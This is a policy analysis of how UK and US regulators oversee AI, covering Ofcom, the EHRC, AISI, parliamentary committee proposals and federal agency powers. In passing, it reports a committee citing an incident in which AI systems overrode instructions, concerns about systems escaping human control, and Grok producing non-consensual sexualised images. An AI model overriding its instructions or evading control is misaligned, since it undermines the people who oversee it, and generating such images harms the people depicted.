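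She said the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers. If an AI system seems to discriminate, the commission can already demand evidence and examine the data behind it. She described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognizing black faces, failed to recognize him. The law gave him a way to challenge this, but he couldn't have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. With more money, the commission would also look at AI in social security and criminal justice, where it sees less regulation.

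#### Skill

Some sector regulators lack machine-learning skill, but others employ specialists. Ofcom, which has around 60 AI and machine-learning specialists, told the committee it had the resources to keep up. Bird & Bird reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has an 80-person data, technology and analytics unit, but that other regulators have too little money and expertise to respond to AI "in a meaningful way". Regulators can reduce this gap by sharing staff and knowledge, as four of them already do through a joint forum for digital regulators.

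A legal power can also make up for a regulator's lack of expertise. William Malcolm of the ICO said a recent data law would let the regulator require a technical report on an AI system, written by outside experts and paid for by the company. The ICO would still need people who could choose the right questions and judge the answers, but it wouldn't have to employ a specialist in every kind of model. This could work well for recommenders and recruitment tools, which companies build and test in widely different ways.

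#### Legal power

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked whether any of the three regulators could approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that companies must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it cannot veto them. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom didn't answer directly, but said elsewhere in the hearing that Ofcom has no powers over the "upstream layer", meaning the developers whose models other services use.

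Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, since both can do great good and great damage, and argued that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Her comparison supports checking dangerous products before people use them more strongly than it supports a single AI regulator, because the medicines regulator is a sector regulator. It already covers some AI, since software with a medical purpose will usually count as a medical device, and Bird & Bird notes that it must then meet the device rules before going on the market. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly provides for authorizing self-driving vehicles before they use British roads. The lack of prior approval is therefore a much larger gap for ad recommenders and recruitment tools than for driving or medical models.

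The experience of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) shows that skilled staff can't make up for missing legal powers. Since December 2023 it has opened merger investigations into five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Bird & Bird reports that in four of the five cases the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction to examine the deal in depth. A 2024 law added another test for jurisdiction. The firm thinks the Amazon deal might have met this test, but it was not yet in force when the CMA looked at the deal.

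A regulator can have enough money, skill and power to act and still choose to hold back, so a lack of these doesn't explain every complaint. The head of the Financial Conduct Authority has said that it will pursue only "egregious failures that are not dealt with" when firms try out AI, and the law firm Bird & Bird reports that it had taken no enforcement action over AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee found that financial regulators' approach gave firms "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply, according to HFW, another law firm. A clearer instruction from ministers might help more with that than a larger budget or a new law.

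#### The size of the models

The harms Stephenson described had little to do with very large models. She cited a Home Office report that found the face-matching algorithm used with the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%. She also said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit, and that 63% of those it identified had not left permanently. Some had returned by land from Ireland, so the travel data did not record their return.

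Both systems are specialized and almost certainly took far less than 10^25 operations to train, so a frontier AI law modeled on California's or the EU's would not cover them. Better data and a quick way to appeal would have helped the families who lost child benefit, and neither remedy depends on the model's size.

#### Coordination or a single regulator

None of the witnesses asked for a single AI regulator. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly first, including for joint work, and then deal with any gaps. Breeze called the question "a very live debate". He said that if the government created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about foundation models, but thought the ICO had the powers it needed over personal data.

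Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that the regulators favored a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator". In the transcript, the witnesses were more cautious. They clearly preferred coordination, but Breeze said only what Ofcom would want if such a body existed. They also had an obvious interest in keeping their responsibilities. Stephenson's argument about money is still persuasive, because a new AI regulator on a frozen budget would soon have the same problem as the EHRC.

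### One AI law and one oversight body

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a different conclusion from its witnesses. Its report of September 14, 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, calls for an AI law covering all sectors and a single, independent body to oversee it. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee argued that existing laws apply mainly when someone puts an AI system to use. This makes the user responsible for problems the designer may have caused.

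According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the proposed body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, and be able to block a launch or order a product off the market. It would also issue binding codes of practice, punish companies that broke them, and order remedies in individual cases without making people pay for a court case. That would help someone like the Uber Eats driver, whose main difficulty was finding an affordable way to complain.

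This horizontal law would sort systems by the risk they pose to people's rights, so it would not be a frontier AI law. The tests Mondaq describes do not include training compute. An ad recommender of any size could have to disclose that AI was influencing what people saw, if the effect on them was significant. The committee also wants to ban some practices, including subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling. For an advertising company, Parliament's definition of inappropriate profiling could matter more than any compute threshold.

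Many of the committee's findings apply to specialized models. Discrimination is a risk with recruitment and face-matching tools, for instance, and people often don't know that such a tool has affected a decision about them or how to challenge that decision. The privacy findings apply only partly. Identifying people from their faces is usually a specialized task, but concerns about scraping the web for training data mostly involve large language models.

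Other findings concern only general-purpose models and don't apply to a model that predicts the probability of a click. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says the committee heard about language models whose behavior nobody can fully predict, and cited an OpenAI security incident in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can override instructions. The committee wants a ban on developing very powerful systems that might escape human control, and wants developers of powerful models to be legally required to submit them for testing.

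A new AI regulator could duplicate existing work on some specialized models. A self-driving car already needs authorization, and a second approval from a general AI body would add little unless it could test something the vehicle authorities couldn't. The law firm Brabners warns in *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) that a regulator covering every sector might apply the same rules everywhere and lack the specialist knowledge to see how healthcare differs from legal services.

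The best answer to this objection is to give the central body only the work that nobody else does. It could run the complaints service, act where no regulator has a clear role, and require developers to pass information to the companies that use their models. The vehicle and medicines regulators would keep their approvals. The committee's proposal could develop in that direction, but a single body with power to approve high-risk systems in every sector would have a much broader role.

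### A separate regulator for frontier models

Two months later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, which concentrated much more on frontier developers. SCL, an association for technology law professionals, reports that former employees questioned the industry's safety culture and described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each sets its own safety threshold and decides for itself whether its models meet it.

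The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator to enforce it. That regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept.

SCL lists ten weaknesses that the committee found in Britain's safeguards. The table sorts them by the kind of model they concern, which is a judgment and not part of the committee's findings.

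| Weakness | Which models it concerns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Both | A regulator can't enforce a limit that nobody has set |
| No legal power to access models | Both | The model behind a product may never leave the developer, as with Meta's GEM |
| No independent check of developers' safety claims | Both | Least serious where a product already needs approval |
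| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Mostly general-purpose | An ad ranker has no ability to break out of a test |
| No mandatory safety assessment before high-risk systems go into use | Both | Least serious for medical devices and self-driving cars |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Both | A robot's near miss can warn other developers too |
| No power to stop unsafe development or use | Development: mostly general-purpose. Use: both | A narrow model usually does harm only once people use it |
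| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Mostly general-purpose | Some biology models are an exception |
| Poor liability rules and routes to redress | Both | People need a remedy whatever the model's size |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Both | Staff may know about a problem before any regulator does |

Most of the weaknesses therefore also apply to specialized models, although much of the evidence came from people who build general-purpose ones. It is less clear whether the remedies would cover specialized models. SCL describes duties on developers of "designated high-risk systems", and a law would have to say who designates a system and on what grounds. Designation based on training compute and generality, as in the EU, would leave recommenders and driving models outside the new regulator's powers, while designation based on severity of harm might bring in driving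 models.

The two committees could both be right about different models. The case for stopping a training run is strongest when a model might do something dangerous before its release. For a recommender, a regulator can usually wait until the company wants to use the model, provided it can then examine the model and order changes. If a law gave one regulator the same powers over both kinds, the regulator would use a lot of scarce expertise checking training runs that pose little danger.

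### AISI's resources and its lack of powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, ten times what it later offered all the regulators for AI skills. That sum would fund the EHRC for nearly six years at its frozen budget. The £100 million was start-up funding, not an annual budget, so this comparison exaggerates the difference in yearly spending, but it shows where the government put its money first.

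The difference in staff is smaller. By 2025, AISI had roughly 100 technical staff, while the CMA's data unit had 80 people and Ofcom had about 60 AI specialists. But AISI can concentrate on advanced models, while the regulators' experts also have to deal with matters such as mergers and illegal content. The EHRC is struggling to pay for its basic duties and could not afford to build a team like AISI's.

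AISI has money and expertise but no legal powers, the opposite of the EHRC's problem. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* notes that developers work with AISI voluntarily. Mondaq reports that Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, and calls this a first for a major model. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* had already reported in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November.

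The human rights committee would give AISI a basis in law and make developers of powerful models submit them to it. The business committee would leave enforcement to a separate regulator and have AISI supply technical evidence. Under the second approach, developers may talk more openly to AISI's scientists, who couldn't fine them, and the people who measure a risk wouldn't also have to defend a decision to ban a product. But the new regulator would need its own experts to understand AISI's evidence, so one more public body in Britain would be trying to recruit them.

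For specialized models, AISI would probably be most useful as a source of expertise. Breeze told the human rights committee that Ofcom's work with AISI was very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over developers. AISI staff could help a road or medicines regulator design tests for a very large model, and the regulator would use its own powers to act on the results. That would be far cheaper than building a large AI team in each of 13 or 19 regulators, but it would not help with a model that no regulator has the power to inspect.

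### The government's position and OpenAI's

The government had not accepted either committee's case by late November 2026. In January, Narayan had told Parliament that collaboration between regulators was key to an effective system and was already extensive. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due by November 14. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments, and the group has joined others in writing to the prime minister to complain. Ministers have hinted at an AI bill for some time, but Mondaq reported in September that they had not published a consultation on one.

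According to Mondaq, OpenAI suggested that Britain replace its sector-specific approach with rules written for AI and give AISI a central role, which goes further than the government seems to want. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and* describes a related OpenAI proposal for mandatory national safety rules. These would include independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development, and would apply to the largest AI companies rather than to small firms experimenting with language models.

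TechRadar points out that OpenAI has an interest in this proposal, because rich companies can afford independent testing more easily than smaller rivals can. That is a good reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI would also face duties it can currently avoid, and both committees heard plenty of evidence for independent testing from people with no stake in the company.

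The weakest part of OpenAI's suggestion is replacing the sector approach. Rules for the largest frontier developers could add to the work of existing regulators but could not take it over. They would not set out how a recruiter should test a hiring tool for bias, or help a courier whose employer's software can't recognize his face. The courier would still need the Equality Act and an EHRC with enough money to take his case.

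## Ofcom and recommender systems

Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms, post and online platforms in the United Kingdom. It has most of what a regulator like the EHRC lacks: AI specialists, a recent law written for platforms and the power to impose very large fines. That makes it a favorable test of sector regulation, because if Ofcom can't get a platform to fix a very large recommender, most other regulators would probably do worse.

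### How the Online Safety Act applies to a ranking model

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services, regardless of which models they use. It covers services where users see each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, the duties on illegal content took effect on March 17, 2025, and the duties to protect children took effect on July 25.

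Suppose a video platform replaces the model that ranks its feed with one that took 100 times more compute to train. The platform's duties under the Act depend on what the new model might show people. The Act sets no compute threshold, and the platform doesn't need Ofcom's permission to make the change.

The platform must first assess the risk that users will see illegal content and that children will see harmful content. It must update that assessment before making any significant change to the service. In its AI strategy for 2025/26, Ofcom (2025) gives adding an AI chatbot as an example of such a change. A new ranking model that greatly altered what people saw would presumably count too. On October 6, 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature, before launching it.

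This duty applies before release, which partly answers the complaint that sector regulators act too late. But the company writes the assessment itself. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) describes "unacceptable issues" with many of the more than 100 assessments that the regulator collected. Meta, Roblox, Snap and YouTube have since agreed to tell Ofcom whenever they update an assessment because of a significant change, which is more than the Act requires. TikTok agreed to do so only where the Act requires it.

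The platform must also control what its feed shows to children. According to Ofcom's March summary of the rules (Ofcom, 2026), platforms must keep pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders away from under-18s altogether. They must not push other harmful content, such as violent material and dangerous challenges, to children in their feeds. This second rule is largely about ranking, because a video can stay on the platform as long as the recommender doesn't promote it to children.

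Ofcom's codes of practice recommend that platforms design their recommender systems to filter harmful content out of children's feeds and let children say that they don't want to see something. The codes also recommend that some services collect safety measurements when they test changes to these systems. A platform can comply in other ways if they work. The legal duty is to use "proportionate systems and processes", so one harmful video in a child's feed doesn't by itself prove a breach.

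To check compliance, Ofcom can send a company legally binding questions and fine it for late, incomplete or inaccurate answers. Newer powers let it test the company's systems, view them remotely, or require a skilled person's report, in which an outside expert examines them. Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* describes these powers as allowing a form of independent audit, in which Ofcom could watch a platform's algorithms work in real time.

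*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) describes what happens if Ofcom suspects a breach. Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision, lets the company reply and then makes a final decision. It can order specific changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% figure applies once that revenue exceeds £180 million. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

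### Children's feeds in 2026

Ofcom used some of these powers on recommenders in 2026. On March 12, it wrote to the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube with four demands, including safer feeds for children, and gave them seven weeks to reply. Meta promised to extend content settings for teenagers from Instagram to Facebook. TikTok and YouTube said their feeds were already safe and offered no significant changes. Ofcom also legally required Meta, TikTok and YouTube to answer questions about their recommenders and content moderation. In May, it was still considering whether to use its newer inspection powers.

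Ofcom's case for acting rests partly on surveys of children. In late 2025, 73% of those aged 11 to 17 said they had come across harmful content online in the previous four weeks, about the same as in the spring, before the children's duties took effect. When asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through their feed, the most common route. If that share is typical, even a perfect recommender would prevent only about a third of these encounters, though children's memories of a single occasion are a rough guide.

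On July 16, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok. The case covers both TikTok's systems for keeping harmful content from children and its methods for identifying which users are children, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026). Those methods matter as much as the ranking model, because a filter on children's feeds doesn't protect a 12-year-old whom TikTok mistakes for an adult. TikTok uses age inference models, which estimate a user's age from other information. Ofcom's research suggested that such models may have failed to identify a significant proportion of children.

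TikTok denied any breach and said its age checks were in line with those of its major peers, according to *UK regulator to probe TikTok on child safety measures* (Bedi, 2026). Ofcom expected to spend at least three months gathering evidence before it could decide whether the company had broken the law.

The early results are poor. In October 2026, Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* reported that an Ofcom review had found "no significant change" in the proportion of children encountering harmful material during the first nine months of the duties. The review found reductions on some services, including Facebook and YouTube, even though YouTube had made no new commitment to make children's feeds safer. The review didn't cover the period after Ofcom increased the pressure in spring 2026, so it doesn't show whether the March demands worked.

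A shortage of machine-learning skill doesn't seem to be the main reason for the slow progress. In *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*, Ofcom compares formal investigations to criminal court cases, which take time, and says other approaches often prevent harm more quickly. But those approaches depend on companies being willing to change. Meta, TikTok and X are also challenging Ofcom's powers in court, so it needs money for lawyers however many engineers it has. Eastern Eye quotes its warning that it could be "absolutely clobbered legally by deep-pocketed individuals and firms".

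Ministers plan a blunter measure, a ban on under-16s using TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and several other platforms. They expect it to start in spring 2027. If the ban works, Ofcom's duties on children's feeds there will mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds, along with any younger children who get around it. Ministers would have less need for a ban if they expected Ofcom to make those feeds safe soon.

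### Ofcom's staff and technical tools

In June 2025, Ofcom had more than 100 technology experts, including about 60 AI specialists. Some of the specialists had experience building AI tools, such as software that estimates people's ages from images. Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies under the Online Safety Act, or roughly 1,700 for each AI specialist, and it also regulates telecoms, broadcasting and post. However, only a few of those companies run very large recommenders, so the ratio exaggerates the shortage of specialists to oversee them.

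Ofcom's AI strategy for 2026/27 (Ofcom, 2026) describes what the experts can do but does not update the staff figures. They can test safety tools such as content moderation and watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-made images) in Ofcom's Online Safety Technology Lab. In one experiment, staff measured how far people could remove common watermarks. Ofcom is also considering using outside AI-assurance firms to audit systems against specific legal requirements.

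Most of the new online-safety research Ofcom plans for 2026/27 concerns generative AI, including search engines that write answers and chatbots that act as companions. Recommenders get less attention, although Ofcom had recently completed a project on designing them responsibly when it published the previous year's strategy. The strategy commits Ofcom to a "bias against intervention" and lets companies deploy AI without Ofcom's approval.

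For many purposes, Ofcom doesn't need to understand a ranking model's parameters. Its researchers could open test accounts as 13-year-olds, watch a few videos about dieting and record what the feed showed next. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced a broadly similar test in February and March 2026, a behavioral audit of X and its chatbot using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Such a test can show that a feed is harmful without showing why. To judge whether a particular change would help, Ofcom needs the company's own experiments and someone who can spot what the company left out.

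### Grok on X and in its own app

The chatbot in that audit was Grok, made by xAI (now SpaceXAI). Grok has an account on X and also works as a separate app. In early January 2026, reports emerged that people were using that account to make and share undressed images of real people and sexualized images of children. Ofcom contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain its safeguards, and opened a formal investigation on January 12.

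Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before introducing or changing the Grok feature. Ofcom is also investigating how X prevented illegal images from appearing, how quickly it removed them and whether it kept pornography away from children. Ofcom could investigate these matters because X is a platform where users share content, and the Act treats an AI-made image in a post like any other image.

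On February 3, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the separate app over the creation of illegal images. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot at all if it talks only to its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Even when the Act does cover a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot makes.

| How someone makes or shares an image | Does the Act cover the image? |
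|---|---|
| A user posts a Grok image on X | Yes, like any other post |
| A chatbot makes an image that users can share with each other inside the service | Yes |
| A chatbot shows an image in results from searching the web | Yes, as search content |
| A chatbot makes a pornographic image for one user | Yes, but only through the duty to keep children from seeing it |
| A chatbot makes a non-pornographic image for one user, without searching the web | No |

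The same model could therefore make the same illegal picture in two places, and Ofcom could investigate only one of them. An earlier case had a similar limitation. By January 2026, Ofcom had fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake naked images of people, for lacking robust age checks to keep children out, not for what it did to the people in the images.

Other laws covered some of what was missing. On February 3, the ICO opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering how xAI developed Grok and whether it had safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data. Data protection law allowed the ICO to examine conduct by the developer that another regulator could not investigate. Creating or requesting such images also became illegal on February 6, although this mainly helps in cases against users.

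Ofcom got further changes through persuasion. SpaceXAI blocked the app from making images of real people in revealing clothing. It later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornographic images in the app, or having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. These changes were useful, but Ofcom could not have used the Act to compel the restriction on revealing images that weren't pornographic. Voluntary limits can also fail. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualized images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented.

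A permanent solution needs legislation. In June, Ofcom was preparing for new powers following the Crime and Policing Act, but the government had not yet introduced the secondary legislation to grant them. In October, Ofcom was still talking to SpaceXAI about how the Online Safety Act applied to the separate app. The gap affects many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts chatbot use among adults at two-thirds.

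Ofcom has tightened its demands on platforms that spread the images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that rules announced in November will also require platforms to ban users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material. Ofcom expects those rules to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

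Ofcom's investigation into X has produced one definite improvement. Ofcom found that some account holders could see pornography on X without proving they were adults, and X fixed the problem. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. Nine months after opening the investigation, it had not issued even a provisional decision.

### Where Ofcom's powers stop

For a recommender that ranks posts, the Online Safety Act is much more useful than a frontier AI law. Ofcom can order a platform to change its feed whether the model behind it took 10^20 or 2 × 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 would exempt both models. Even a frontier law that covered the larger one would test for the wrong risks, since testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon doesn't reveal whether it shows eating-disorder videos to a 13-year-old. The EU's Digital Services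 Act also regulates the platform instead of the model. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes the duties under that Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content.

The British Act works because it lists particular harms, but the list also limits what Ofcom can do. The duties on children's feeds concern harmful content, so Ofcom would find it harder to challenge a feed that keeps a child awake until 3 a.m. with harmless videos. Ofcom also gives ad recommenders such as Meta's GEM less attention in its plans. The clearest proposal for ads in its 2026/27 strategy is a draft code of practice on fraudulent advertising.

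Ofcom also has no mandate to examine what a platform's other models can do, or what its recommender could do outside the feed if the company rebuilt it from a language model. Its role in cybersecurity is similarly limited. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, Ofcom worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to inform the companies it regulates about the risks. Ofcom can use its powers over the security of telecoms networks to press phone companies to strengthen their defenses, but it can't require Anthropic to test the model or delay its release.

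### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

When a problem falls within several regulators' remits, Britain relies mainly on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum lets them share research and skills, but each regulator keeps its own legal powers. In 2024/25 the forum piloted a service giving companies free, informal advice on AI.

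In March 2026, the forum published a paper on AI agents, systems that can plan a task and carry it out with little supervision. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes the paper's example of a large retailer with an AI shopping assistant. If the assistant decides who gets credit or a discount, the ICO may need to check how it uses personal data. If it recommends a loan, financial rules apply. Ofcom may have to treat it as a search service if it gathers information from other websites, and the competition authority may object if it steers shoppers away from rivals. Each of the four regulators might have to act without seeing the whole problem.

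The regulators agree that existing law still applies when a company uses an agent, and none of them will accept "my agent did it" as a defense. They are less sure how to divide responsibility when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it.

Assigning responsibility gets even harder when agents deal with each other. Suppose the retailer's assistant exchanges customer data with a lender's agent, the two combine their records, and a shopper is wrongly refused credit. The forum's paper does not settle who controlled the combined data or which company broke data protection law. Companies and others who responded to the forum suggested requiring firms to manage risks across their AI suppliers. The paper also raises the idea of "transparency agents" that would monitor transactions between other agents and keep records. These records would help investigators reconstruct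 what happened, but regulators would still have to decide who was legally responsible.

The forum's membership also limits what it can do. The EHRC, which is responsible for discrimination law, is not a member, so it would have to join the retailer's case from outside. No member has the job of checking whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody has yet used in a product, and closer cooperation can only help the four regulators combine the powers they already have.

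## The United States' reliance on existing federal agencies

American policy starts from much the same idea as Britain's. The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework*, published on March 20, 2026, recommends that Congress create no "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It would leave sector-specific uses of AI to existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and to industry-led standards.

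This approach is easy to apply to a driving model or a diagnostic tool, since the United States already has a road-safety agency and a medical-device regulator. It is harder to apply to an ad recommender, because no federal agency regulates online platforms as Ofcom does. The closest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy. In the framework's only mention of targeted advertising, the White House asks Congress to confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data also apply to AI.

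*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the White House's nonbinding framework makes recommendations but gives federal agencies no instructions. CSET also notes that the White House left Congress to work out how sector regulators should govern AI, and that the framework gives little attention to frontier risks. On these risks, the White House asks only that national-security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns.

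The framework also leaves it unclear who would regulate how companies train and test their models. Sector regulators would oversee "applications", and there would be no new federal body. States could not regulate development at all, because the White House considers it an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. CSET suspects the administration would like Congress to stop the states from acting and then not act itself. The lack of a clear regulator matters little for a driving model, which reaches the public inside a car that must meet safety rules, but it matters more for a model like Meta's GEM, which mostly stays inside the company.

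### The case for using existing agencies

*White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, gives the main reasons for supporting the plan. It argues that a growing number of contradictory state laws makes AI expensive to develop, and that one light national standard would help American companies compete with China. It also endorses the recommendation against a new rulemaking body. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

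These are mostly arguments against state laws. Congress could accept all of them, override the states and still give the work to a new federal agency. The case for existing agencies depends on their expertise, which even some people who prefer this approach doubt. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, says his default is to apply existing laws within each sector. But when he considers who should test frontier companies' models, he expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand them.

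### What agencies know about their own powers

An agency that knows its industry well may still be unsure which of its legal powers apply to AI. To find out, the first Trump administration told agencies in November 2020 to write plans for regulating AI. The instruction came from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and reviews their rules. Each plan was to list the statutes that gave the agency authority over AI, the information it collected about AI from the companies it regulated, and any rules it was considering. The plans were due in May 2021.

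*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) divided two executive orders and one statute on AI into 45 requirements, then searched public records for evidence that the government had met each one. It could verify fewer than 40%. Only five of the 41 agencies it checked for a regulatory plan had published one. It also checked up to 220 agencies for a list of their own uses of AI, and nearly half had not published one.

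These counts are several years old, and they measure what agencies published, not what they knew. The deadline for the plans also fell four months into a new presidency. Still, 36 of 41 agencies published no answer to a basic question about their powers that the 2026 framework assumes they can answer.

In a May 2025 report on AI in financial services, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the regulator of credit unions gave them only limited guidance on managing the risks of their models. The regulator also had no authority to examine the companies that supply credit unions with AI. GAO first asked Congress to grant that authority in 2015. Ofcom similarly lacks some powers over developers whose models other services use.

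A July 2025 GAO report found that 11 agencies had nearly doubled their uses of AI in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Officials said their difficulties with generative AI included a shortage of technical resources and money. The report was about agencies using AI, not regulating it, but agencies need many of the same staff for both.

### Old statutes and new models

An agency that knows its powers may still have to persuade a judge that they cover AI. From 1984 to 2024, under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to the agency by law.

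The FTC has had power over unfair practices since 1938. Suppose it used that power to issue a rule against tuning a recommender to keep teenagers scrolling past midnight. Before 2024, the agency could have defended the rule by arguing that its reading of the statute was reasonable. Now a company could ask a judge to decide independently whether the statute covers this practice, and the FTC's experience would count only as far as the judge found it convincing.

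The major questions doctrine makes it even harder for an agency to regulate ambitiously under an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. If the FTC required every frontier developer to get a license before training a model, a court would almost certainly ask where Congress had authorized that.

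These limits have much less effect on specialized models inside regulated products. Congress gave the road-safety agency power over safety defects in vehicles, whether in the brakes or the software, so the agency can recall a driving model without a creative reading of the statute. The legal risk is greater for recommenders, and greatest for general-purpose models, because no existing statute was written with either in mind.

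On July 1, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After *Loper Bright*, a court hearing the dispute would not have to defer to the FTC's interpretation of the law.

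### Giving every agency the same powers

Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving existing agencies new powers. In *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, a 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution, Alex Engler proposed giving every agency the same two powers over algorithms that make important decisions in its field. An agency could subpoena the information needed to audit an algorithm, and it could write binding rules for the algorithms that affect people most.

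This plan is attractive because agencies' powers currently differ for historical reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can sue over biased hiring, but it can't write binding rules under the main federal law against job discrimination. A housing regulator facing the same kind of screening software may be able to write binding rules.

The *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, contains the rulemaking half of Engler's idea. It would let any agency that enforces a federal law make rules about algorithms likely to contribute materially to violations of that law. Breaking such a rule would count as breaking the law itself for the agency's civil and administrative enforcement. According to the bill's findings, existing laws may already prohibit some harmful uses, but uncertainty about agencies'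 authority may be an obstacle.

*Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives an example from housing. A landlord's screening software might give lower scores to applicants from mostly Black or Hispanic areas, even when their income and credit match those of approved applicants. The housing department could then require companies to test such software for discrimination before anyone uses it.

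The bill has no compute threshold, so the rules could apply to both a small screening tool and an ad recommender trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the recommender showed engineering jobs mostly to men, the employment commission could write a rule about it. The FTC could also act faster than usual, because the bill would let agencies use the standard federal procedure instead of the extra steps the FTC normally has to follow when it makes rules about unfair practices.

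An agency would still have to ask the public for evidence at least 60 days before proposing a rule, unless it already had a sufficient record. It would also have to consult federal technical experts as appropriate, review the rule within three years and drop it if it no longer made sense. An agency that identified a problem but chose not to write a rule would have to explain that choice to Congress every two years. These explanations would provide some of the information that the 2020 memo failed to produce.

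The bill's main weakness is that it leaves out the subpoena power Engler proposed. An agency could make a rule only if it concluded, from evidence "available to the agency", that an algorithm was likely to contribute to violations. For an ad recommender, the best evidence is in the company's logs and experiments. Some agencies can already demand those records, but others would have to rely on complaints, outside researchers and whatever the company chose to tell them. A common audit power would help those agencies more than the authority to write rules they lack the evidence to support.

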